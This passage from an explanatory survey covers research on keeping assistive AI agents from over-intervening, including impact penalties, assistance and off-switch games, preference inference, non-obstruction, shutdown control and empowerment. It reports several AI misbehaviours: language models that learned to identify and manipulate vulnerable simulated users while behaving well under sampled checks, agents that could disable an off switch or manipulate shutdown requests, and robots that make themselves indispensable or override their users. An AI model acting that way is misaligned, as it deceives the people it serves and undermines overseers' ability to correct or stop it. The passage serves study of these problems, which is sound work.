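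Overman and Bayati also used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each action for harm, honesty, fairness, trust and respect for other people's autonomy.

| Setting, with a target rate of 10% | Violations without penalty | Violations with penalty | Share of reward kept |
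|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 21.5% | 10.9% | 91% |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 30.0% | 8.2% | 76% |

The penalty clearly reduced violations, but another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled them and may have missed some. The results therefore show that the method can meet a target for detected violations. The games also use characters in a fixed script instead of real people.

The games have no do-nothing action, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations as the fallback. In a separate test on computer code, they compared four ways of choosing the fallback. The rate of harmful choices stayed between 9.8% and 11.1% across all four, against a target of 10%. This result helps answer the objection about idle drivers, but a harmless option was always available in that test. Waiting does harm when a pan is on fire, so the agent would need a fallback that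 depends on the situation.

Overseers might also help with sub-agents, because they can object to building a helper regardless of how it affects the first agent's abilities. Overman and Bayati did not test this. The overseers have to recognize harm and autonomy, so the designer gives up the original aim of a penalty that works without human values. Respect for autonomy is one of five scores in a single sum, so an agent can still take an action that scores poorly on autonomy if the action is useful enough. Overman and Bayati warn that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for preventing rare catastrophes.

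## Learning the goal from the person's choices (from 2016)

Krakovna came to doubt that an impact penalty could be both useful and independent of human values. In her AXRP interview, she mentions Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool as it walks past. People may not care if it was ordinary water, but the agent can't tell whether it did any damage without knowing something about what they wanted.

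Since 2016, other researchers have tried to get this knowledge from people's choices. They treat a person's actions as evidence of that person's goal and give the agent the task of helping with it.

### The assistance game

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the older method of learning from behaviour, an algorithm watches someone act, assumes they are acting well, and works out which reward function would explain their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this method to make robots helpful. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts their reward function will try to get coffee for itself. Also, someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

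They proposed modelling the situation as a game, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It is a stochastic game between a person H and a robot R, with three additions:

- There is a set Θ of possible goals. At the start, chance picks one goal, θ, from a probability distribution that both players know. H sees θ and R doesn't.
- Both players receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the goal.
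- Each player sees what the other does, so R can learn about θ from H's actions.

The robot therefore always aims to get the person what they want, and it gets better at this as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person and the robot can do as well as possible using only the current state, the robot's current beliefs about θ and, for the person, θ itself.

Sharing a reward with the robot gives the person a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items of either kind, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot can conclude from this only that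 θ is above 0.5, so it estimates 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, the two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that θ is close to 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The same action can therefore imply different values of θ. If someone who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, θ is above 0.5, but if they are teaching the robot, θ is above about 0.55. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this a distinctive feature of assistance games: what the robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal.

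An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues also had an agent help with a goal it couldn't see, but the model treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this the key difference from their own model, because only a person who is a player in the game can have a reason to teach the agent.

According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier tests of assistance games used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is much closer to the variety of things people want, although the person's true goal still has to be one of them.

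The basic game also has only one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a robot serves several people, they may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose one resident likes the house at 18 degrees and another at 22, and the robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures they choose. If the first chooses 18, the second can get 22 by choosing 26. But the second must then sit in a room at 26 degrees while the robot watches, which makes misleading it less attractive. The paper studies how far such losses keep people honest.

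### Letting the person stop the agent

An agent that is unsure of the goal has a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a single decision.

Suppose an agent finds a pan simmering on an unattended stove and considers switching off the burner. If the resident has forgotten the pan, this is worth 10. If the resident is reducing a sauce, it is worth −12. The agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the resident forgot. It has three options:

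- It can switch off the burner at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average.
- It can leave the burner alone, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and let the resident allow it or stop it. If the resident always judges correctly, this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is better than acting by 4.8, the expected harm the resident prevents (0.4 × 12). The paper's first theorem generalises this result. If the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This holds even if the agent is 99% sure the action is good. The agent would have acted in this example under Horvitz's threshold without the option of asking, since 0.6 is above 12/22 (about 0.55).

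The result depends on the agent treating the resident's answer as evidence. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that the resident will stop it 40% of the time, but treats this as random, like a power cut. Deferring then looks worth only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, so the agent switches off the burner without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with this model never does better by deferring.

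This is the clearest mathematical support for the idea that agents over-intervene because they model people as objects. But the agent defers only because the person's answer is informative, so it would have the same reason to defer to a thermometer that could reliably distinguish a sauce from a forgotten pan. If the designer thinks the resident should decide because it is their dinner, the designer has to add that to the agent's objective.

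The game also assumes that waiting for an answer does no harm, which is false if the pan is about to catch fire. In the game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act.

### When the agent misjudges the person

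Residents also make mistakes. If the resident gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 12 = 6 − 10.8e

This is more than 1.2 only when e is below 4.8/10.8, or about 0.44, so the agent should defer even to a resident who is wrong 40% of the time.

The limit falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the resident forgot the pan, acting is worth 8.9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only while e is below about 0.06. If it is completely sure, it should defer only to somebody who never errs. Not deferring can be right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

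The agent over-intervenes again if it is wrong about either quantity. Suppose it is right to be 60% sure, and the resident errs one time in ten, but the agent believes they err half the time. It values deferring at 0.6 and acting at 1.2, so it acts, although deferring was worth 4.92. An agent that is too sure of the goal makes the same mistake even if it models the resident's judgement correctly. Designers can't avoid this by making the agent permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

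*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's goal from their orders. At each step the person gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does what it thinks the person would prefer. Milli and colleagues use the term *autonomy advantage* for the extra reward the robot earns compared with following the order.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person is not perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best one, and it gains most when the person makes the most mistakes. This comparison measures only the quality of the outcome, so it leaves out what people lose when an agent takes a decision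 away from them.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model. In their simulations, people choose among ten actions, which differ in ten features that matter to them. When the robot's model lacked some of these features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with a correct model, and still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

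A missing feature can lead a robot to disobey. Suppose a robot thinks that a resident cares only about saving time and money, and the resident asks it to book the slower and more expensive of two taxis because a friend drives it. The robot can't explain the order by any weighting of time against money, so it treats the order as a mistake and books the other taxi.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to catch such errors. The robot uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the goal that would make the person's orders most probable. It then disobeys a person's first order only if no goal it can represent would make that order the best one. It can therefore obey the first ten orders and check, for each one separately, whether its model could have explained it. If the model can't explain too many of them, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this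 check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

Another advantage of the maximum likelihood estimate is that the robot's actions stay the same even if it is wrong about how often the person errs. The theoretically best robot also uses its prior beliefs about the goal, and its actions can change if it makes that error. But the proof assumes that people's mistakes are random and become less frequent when more is at stake. Real people also make systematic mistakes, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience until the models improve.

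### Evidence in the state of a house

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that an agent entering a house can learn a lot about what the residents want even if it has never seen anyone act, because the residents have already arranged the house to suit themselves.

A robot sees an unbroken vase that has stood in a hallway for 20 days. If the resident didn't care about the vase, they might break it with a probability of 0.1 each day, so it would survive 20 days with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If the resident did care, they would walk around it, and it would almost certainly survive. If the robot initially thinks both equally likely, seeing the vase unbroken raises its belief that the resident cares from 50% to about 89%.

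Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for whole reward functions. For each candidate θ, it considers every history that could have led to the present state s₀ and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

The method searches for the reward parameters θ that make the present state most probable, taking prior beliefs into account, and adds the resulting reward to the reward for the robot's task. Shah and colleagues tested this in five grid worlds where the designer had left something out of the task reward.

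| Agent in Shah and colleagues' tests | Avoids a vase | Avoids a moving toy train | Collects apples | Keeps the train supplied with batteries | Avoids a vase the person never went near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Penalty for any departure from the start | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inference from the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

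The agent penalized for any departure from the starting state broke the train at once, because that kept the train in its original position. In the battery world, both penalties counted battery use as damage. The inferring agent observed that one battery was gone and the train was running, and inferred that the person was willing to use batteries to run the train. It can therefore distinguish changes people want from changes they don't, which the penalties in the earlier tests could not do.

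The failure in the last column follows from the method. If the person never went near a vase, it would have survived whether or not they cared about vases, so the robot learned nothing from its survival and broke it. The robot did avoid the vase when it didn't know where the person had started, because it also considered histories in which the person had walked past the vase.

In the apple world, the designer set the task reward to zero. The robot noticed some apples in a basket, inferred that someone wanted apples, and went to pick more. This was a success for the method, but it should worry anyone concerned about over-intervention. Shah and colleagues doubt that this behavior is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was set. They suggest that the robot could use what it infers to tell the person about conflicts and ask questions.

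Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in worlds that change without the agent, because it uses the starting state as its baseline, but they did not test this. The toy train is some evidence against this prediction, because the robot put no value on keeping the train in any particular place. But nobody in Shah and colleagues' worlds does anything after the robot arrives. Whether the robot interferes with people depends on what the house happens to look like when it arrives. If it finds a whole cake on the kitchen table, it could infer that the residents like having a whole cake there, and then it would have a reason to hide the cake from them. A half-eaten cake would be better evidence that cakes are for eating.

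The algorithm also needs a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with neural networks that learn to describe states and infer what came before them. In a physics simulator, the agent could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state from a demonstration. This is a large step beyond grid worlds, but copying a skill is a different problem from learning what not to change.

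### When the agent can change what people want

The assistance game fixes the person's preferences, θ, at the start. Real preferences change, and an agent can influence them. An agent rewarded for satisfying people may earn that reward more easily by changing what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can also change. At each step, the agent's action affects both the state s and the person's outlook θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can then have different values under different θ.

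In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his ordinary state of mind, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Once he believes in them, he rates each one at 100. An agent that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each as he gives it at the time, loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one. Over ten steps it earns 800, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

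Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, the agent will keep him one, and if he changes his mind, it will change it back. Original preferences can even favour changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An agent that serves this ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

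Making the agent plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. An agent that plans only one step ahead has no time to benefit from Bob's conversion, but it will still show him clickbait, which gets an immediate click and makes him trust the recommendations less later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main fault |
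|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Favours persuasion by any means |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Entrenches early views |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their views alone | Often permits only inaction |
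| Myopic | The person's immediate reaction | Favours clickbait |
| Privileged | One that the designer thinks is correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | All possible ones, which must prefer the AI to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They suggest that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them.

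Several of these objectives compare the person with how they would have developed if the agent had done nothing. This applies the inaction baseline to a person's mind, and it has a familiar weakness, since people don't want a tutor or a therapist to leave them as they were. The mathematics alone can't determine which changes are good. If the agent took Bob to his first opera, which he dreaded and then loved, the numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but most people would approve of the opera trip.

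Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective, but they are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) had proposed a narrower remedy, which corresponds roughly to the natural-shifts objective. The designer marks parts of the world, such as users' preferences, as *delicate*, meaning that they are hard to define a reward for and easy to manipulate. The method removes any benefit the agent would get from changing them.

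In the paper's small example, a person stands on a short path beside a river. Suppose a longer path is worth 1, the short path is worth 5 when it is clear, and pushing the person into the river loses 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path, for a total of 4. The new method marks the person's position as delicate, so the agent values each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent takes the longer path. If it finds the person already off the short path, it still takes the short path.

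In the tests, the agent behaved as intended when it always followed its plan. A version that sometimes acted at random occasionally pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, which was now open. The method removes the motive for changing something delicate but doesn't make the agent careful with it. It could also help with scapegoating, because a robot that ignores its own effect on people's decisions gains nothing by threatening them. But the designer would have to mark the right decisions as delicate, and the agent would need a causal model good enough to separate its influence on people from everything else it does.

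Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when that earned approval. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so a developer who checked a sample of ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

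Further safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler. The experiments show that an agent can learn from people's choices which of them it can manipulate, but because the users were simulated, we can't infer how often companies' products manipulate real people.

### The case against modelling people

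This approach depends on a model of the person, and a better model would correct many of the errors above. But Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that such models are themselves dangerous in very capable systems.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has learned what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and the reviewers like the plans. If the AI knows nothing about people, the reviewers' approval is good evidence that the plans are good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have produced plans that merely look good, and the reviewers can't tell the difference because the AI has modelled the judgement they are using. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for an exam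 by studying old exam papers. As the student's mark rises, it becomes weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

They also worry about programming errors. An AI that understands people is close to one that manipulates them, since both require knowing what mistakes people make and what they overlook. And accidentally reversing the sign of an objective is probably worse when the objective is about human welfare than when it is about solving puzzles.

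Kumar and Garrabrant don't present these arguments as decisive, and they list serious difficulties with the alternative. It is hard to tell an AI what to do in a complicated setting without referring to what people want. Even a puzzle contains some information about its designer. They say impact penalties don't need a model of people, but grant that such penalties make most sense for agents acting in the real world, which will probably need to model people anyway.

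Another reply is that preventing an AI from modeling people would make it harder for them to supervise how it reasons. An AI learns about its supervisors when they supervise it closely, so keeping it ignorant of people would mean giving up close supervision, which might be a better safeguard than ignorance.

The argument against human models is weaker for household agents than for a system that designs cities. A robot with no model of people couldn't tell a forgotten pan from a sauce left to simmer, and would have to either ignore the stove or switch it off every time. Avoiding human models may also no longer be possible in practice. Language models learn from human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected AI trained on such writing to be much more likely to develop models of people than AI trained in artificial worlds. A designer can still decide how much the agent's help depends on its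 guesses about what someone wants, and some researchers have tried to make agents helpful without inferring goals at all.

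## Preserving what people are able to do (from 2020)

An agent can help someone without knowing their goal if it leaves them better able to pursue whatever the goal turns out to be. In 2020 Alexander Turner proposed a minimum standard for this, which he called *non-obstruction*. For every goal in some broad set, a person should do at least as well with the agent switched on as with it switched off:

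V(g | on) ≥ V(g | off), for every goal g in the set

V(g | on) is what the person would achieve if they had goal g and pursued it in their own way while the agent was running. Attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own ability to achieve various goals, whereas non-obstruction protects the person's.

Suppose one kitchen robot makes soup at six every evening and keeps the resident out of the kitchen while it works. Another washes up and restocks the cupboards but leaves the cooking to the resident. The table shows how well the resident could achieve each of four goals, scored out of 10.

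| What the resident might want | Robots off | Soup robot on | Washing-up robot on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup at six | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| A family recipe, cooked by hand | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Fresh bread for a neighbour | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| An evening without cooking | 4 | 10 | 4 |

Both robots raise the average from 5.5 to 6.25 without any information about what the resident wants. Only the washing-up robot passes, because it leaves the resident, who does know, able to act on that knowledge.

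Non-obstruction also gives sensible results in the cases where Turner's earlier comparisons failed. A robot that hides the cake fails the test, because a resident who wanted cake would do better with the robot off. A robot that brings tea and leaves the cake alone passes, whatever the resident then decides to eat. A robot fails if it threatens to lock the resident out unless they smash a vase, or if it tells them that a valuable vase is a worthless copy. Neither result requires a definition of coercion or deception. In Turner's own example, a shopper asks an AI for help and ends up with blue shoes, whatever shoes they originally wanted. The AI is probably manipulating the shopper, and it fails the test for most of the preferences they might have had.

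The test is much harder to apply, because it requires knowing what a person would do under every goal, with and without the agent. Turner offered it as a way to think about what we want from agents, not as a rule for an agent to follow. If it were used as a rule, an agent that made three goals much easier to achieve and one slightly harder would fail. Turner allowed a small tolerance, which helps only if the loss is small. The test is also lenient when things would go badly without the agent. If a pan fire was about to burn down the kitchen, a robot that put out the fire and then locked the resident out of the kitchen for a month would pass for most goals.

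### Being able to stop the agent

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what non-obstruction requires when a person can tell an agent to shut down. Their example is a chatbot that earns reward for the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot can influence whether the user asks it to stop, and it can ignore the request and open a new chat window.

They imagine that the person's preferences change, and their behaviour with them. After any such change, the person should do at least as well with the agent as they would if it shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meets this standard, for all changes that don't make the person less watchful, exactly when two conditions hold:

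- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks whenever, given what they know, stopping the agent would be better than letting it continue. The agent has to make sure of this, so it can't hide relevant information.

Doing what the person wants is not enough. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite. It has worked out what the user really wants, so it still shuts down whenever it should. But a user who only wanted the chatbot to obey would get −1 from it, compared with 0 if it shut down. An assistance game can also produce such an agent, which obeys only when obeying serves the person's goal.

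An agent can meet both conditions and still do harm by making itself indispensable. Suppose a resident's cooking is worth 5 to them before a robot arrives. The robot removes the knobs from the stove and controls it by radio, which reduces the value to 1. If the robot then shuts down, nobody can use the stove and the value falls to −4. The robot would obey a request to stop, but the resident has no reason to make one. It passes Carey and Everitt's test because 1 is better than −4, although it would fail if the test compared 1 with the 5 the resident would have had if nobody had ever switched the robot on. Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, *caution*, which requires that shutting the agent down leave the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

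An agent could in principle do its task as well as possible within these three limits. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the person, and Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who could specify that fully could just tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest that attainable utility preservation might provide some caution without requiring knowledge of what is good for the person.

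### Agents that consider who comes next

A designer who doesn't know people's goals may still have a rough idea of what they could be. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) start from a set of possible value functions for other people. Each value function V(s) gives the total reward somebody could expect if the agent left the world in state s. The set might cover several people, or several guesses about one person, and each function has a probability P(V).

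The agent does its task first and other people act afterwards. Its reward at each step is

α₁ · r₁

where r₁ is the reward for its own task. At the last step it also receives

γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where s′ is the state it leaves behind and F measures how good that state is for others. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and if α₁ is 0, it ignores its own task. They propose three versions of F:

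- The average version is Σ P(V) · V(s′).
- The worst-case version is the lowest V(s′) among the functions that have any probability at all.
- The penalty-only version is Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) ), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent loses reward for leaving people worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

Suppose a robot has finished with a stepladder and can leave it in one of three places. Three residents are equally likely to need it next, and each finds it more useful the closer it is.

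| Where the robot leaves the ladder | Value to each resident | Average | Worst case | Penalty-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, where it was | 4, 4, 6 | 4.67 | **4** | **4.67** |
| Upstairs | 9, 9, 1 | **6.33** | 1 | 3 |
| Landing | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | 4.33 |

The robot takes the ladder upstairs under the average version, leaves it on the landing under the worst-case version, and puts it back in the hall under the penalty-only version. Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where agents took turns playing with a doll. The penalty-only version is the most attractive to a designer worried about over-intervention because it gives the agent no reason to do uninvited favours. But it uses the starting-state baseline, which led agents to interfere in earlier tests and might do so again if residents were using things up while the robot worked.

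Alamdari and colleagues' main test is a grid world in which agents collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key to a factory, and make a box there. They lose a point per step. An agent with α₂ at 0 leaves with the key, so the next agent can't make a box. With a small positive α₂, it returns the key on its way out. With a larger α₂, it also carries extra wood to the factory for the next agent, even when the next agent could have fetched the wood with no more effort. The combined reward is highest at an intermediate α₂.

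In another version both agents work at the same time, and the caring agent receives a share of the other's reward at every step.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | Caring agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key if it gives the other agent's points a weight just over 1/90. If the weight is above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, which only transfers 8 points from itself to the other agent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a very small weight.

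The bonus at the last step can give an agent a reason never to finish. Suppose γ is 0.9, α₂ is 1, and the agent expects others to get −33 after it leaves. If it finishes now, its total is −1 − 0.9 × 33, or about −30.7. If it wanders forever, losing a point per step, its total is only −10. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if γ is 1, every step loses it some reward, and finishing is always possible, because waiting forever is then infinitely bad. Requiring γ to be 1 rules out the usual discounting, and in a house, what the robot does while delaying also matters.

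*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. The robot should wash up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other people's food. The paper has no new experiments but presents a version that uses people's skills instead of their value functions. Each skill can start only in certain states. Frying, for example, needs a clean pan. The agent's bonus depends on the probability that someone can start the skill they want to use next. If the next student will fry with probability 0.7 and bake with probability 0.3, leaving the pan dirty reduces the bonus from α₂ to 0.3α₂. With α₂ at 10, the robot washes the pan if doing so reduces its other reward by less than 7.

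All these versions still need a realistic distribution over what people might want or do. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observing people, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but don't explain how to get the distribution that way. In most of their experiments, the agents finish before anyone else starts. This fits tasks a robot does while the residents are out, but few other household tasks.

### Human empowerment

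*Empowerment* is a measure of control that needs no list of goals. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use it to train assistants. For a person in state s, it is

E(s) = max [ H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s) ]

A is a sequence of T actions by the person and S_T is the state it leads to. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among their actions. The formula measures how much the person's actions determine what happens.

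Suppose a resident can walk through any of four doors into four different rooms. Their empowerment over that step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Locking two of the doors reduces it to 1 bit. If they are instead in a faulty lift that stops at one of four floors at random, both entropies are 2 bits and their empowerment is 0, because the button they press has no effect on where the lift stops.

Du and colleagues add this quantity to the agent's reward:

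R = R_original + c · E_human

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on empowerment. In their introductory example, a robot controls several doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal wrongly opens door B. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person couldn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

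This model includes the person's moves in the transition function, so it formally treats the person as an object. Only the extra reward term refers to what the person could do. This suggests that a designer can protect people's options without a better model of how they decide, as long as the objective accounts for those options.

The first test was a grid world where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and a helper could move the blocks. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials for each method. The table shows the share of trials in which the person reached their goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

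| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

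Inferring the goal was faster when the helper had a short, correct list of possible goals. When the list was long or wrong, the helper sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the helper no new information, so neither of them moved again. The empowering helper avoided this because it never acted on a guess about the person's goal. But the test suits empowerment very well, since a trapped person benefits from more room whatever they want.

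In the second test, twenty people played Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands but had no information about where the flags were. Each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot that had the empowerment bonus and 50 with one that didn't. Since exact empowerment takes too long to compute, the bonus measured how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random continuations.

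Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a significant difference. They also agreed more strongly with the bonus that the copilot made parts of the task easier. Their average rating for having enough control over the lander was 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Participants' comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus steadied the lander but left them with less control over its sideways movement.

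The copilot's bonus measured how far the lander could move, regardless of who was steering. If the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and could prevent landing altogether. The copilot over-intervened even though its reward was meant to protect the player's control. Hovering makes sense under this measure because a lander in the air can still go almost anywhere, unlike one that has landed.

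Another copilot for the same game may better preserve players' sense of control. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight participants landed at the target in only 14% of their unaided attempts. They preferred the paper's copilot to a more conventional one for ease of use, control and autonomy. The result is encouraging but not strong evidence, because so few people took part.

### Measuring choice by watching

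Computing empowerment requires a list of the person's possible actions and a simulator in which to try them. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. It maximises the discounted sum of another agent's "choice", which they define in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the other agent, called the leader, can reach in n steps.
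- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader normally behaves.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Franzmeyer and colleagues justify this by pointing out that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources and open options, because these are useful for almost any goal. Although safety researchers usually treat this result as a warning, it also suggests that a helper that provides such things is likely to be useful to a leader whose goal it doesn't know.

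In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid worlds, a leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. They report that their helpers did about as well across three environments as helpers that knew the leader's reward, and sometimes better. They also report that maximising the leader's choice sometimes led to worse behaviour.

The entropy measures can fall when a leader becomes more decided, even if they have the same options. A leader at a fork who takes each path half the time has an entropic choice of 1 bit. If they know where they are going and take the left path 99 times out of 100, it falls to about 0.08 bits, although both paths are still open. Empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases, because it depends on how the leader could act, not on how they usually do. A helper that maximises entropic choice could therefore raise its score by making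 people less decided.

All three measures also gave their lowest values to a dead end. That is reasonable for someone trying to reach an unknown place. But a person's favourite armchair in the corner of a bedroom is also at a dead end, and a helper that maximised choice would have a reason to keep the person from sitting in it.

### Options nobody asked for

People sometimes get rid of options on purpose. Someone giving up smoking might lock their cigarettes in a drawer and give the key to a friend. An agent that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to open the drawer. A person can also have an interest in doing something without help, so an agent that clears every obstacle from their path may spoil what they were doing. Du and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They prefer a robot that clears a hallway, leaving the person as the main actor, to one that carries the person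 down it. But the person might have wanted to move the furniture themselves.

Non-obstruction handles the smoker's case better, since opening the drawer makes the goal of giving up harder to achieve. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which goals count. Every agent obstructs the goal that nobody should ever switch on an AI, so Turner leaves out goals he considers silly. But a resident might reasonably want one evening without a robot in the house, and a designer who excluded that goal would be deciding for the resident.

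Options also differ in how much they matter. Suppose a resident can bring about 100 distinguishable states of the house, ten of which require leaving by the front door. Their empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. If a robot locks the front door, 90 states remain. If it also gives the resident a lamp that can be on or off in each of those states, the total becomes 180, and empowerment rises to about 7.49 bits. By this measure, the resident gained more from the lamp than they lost when the robot locked the door.

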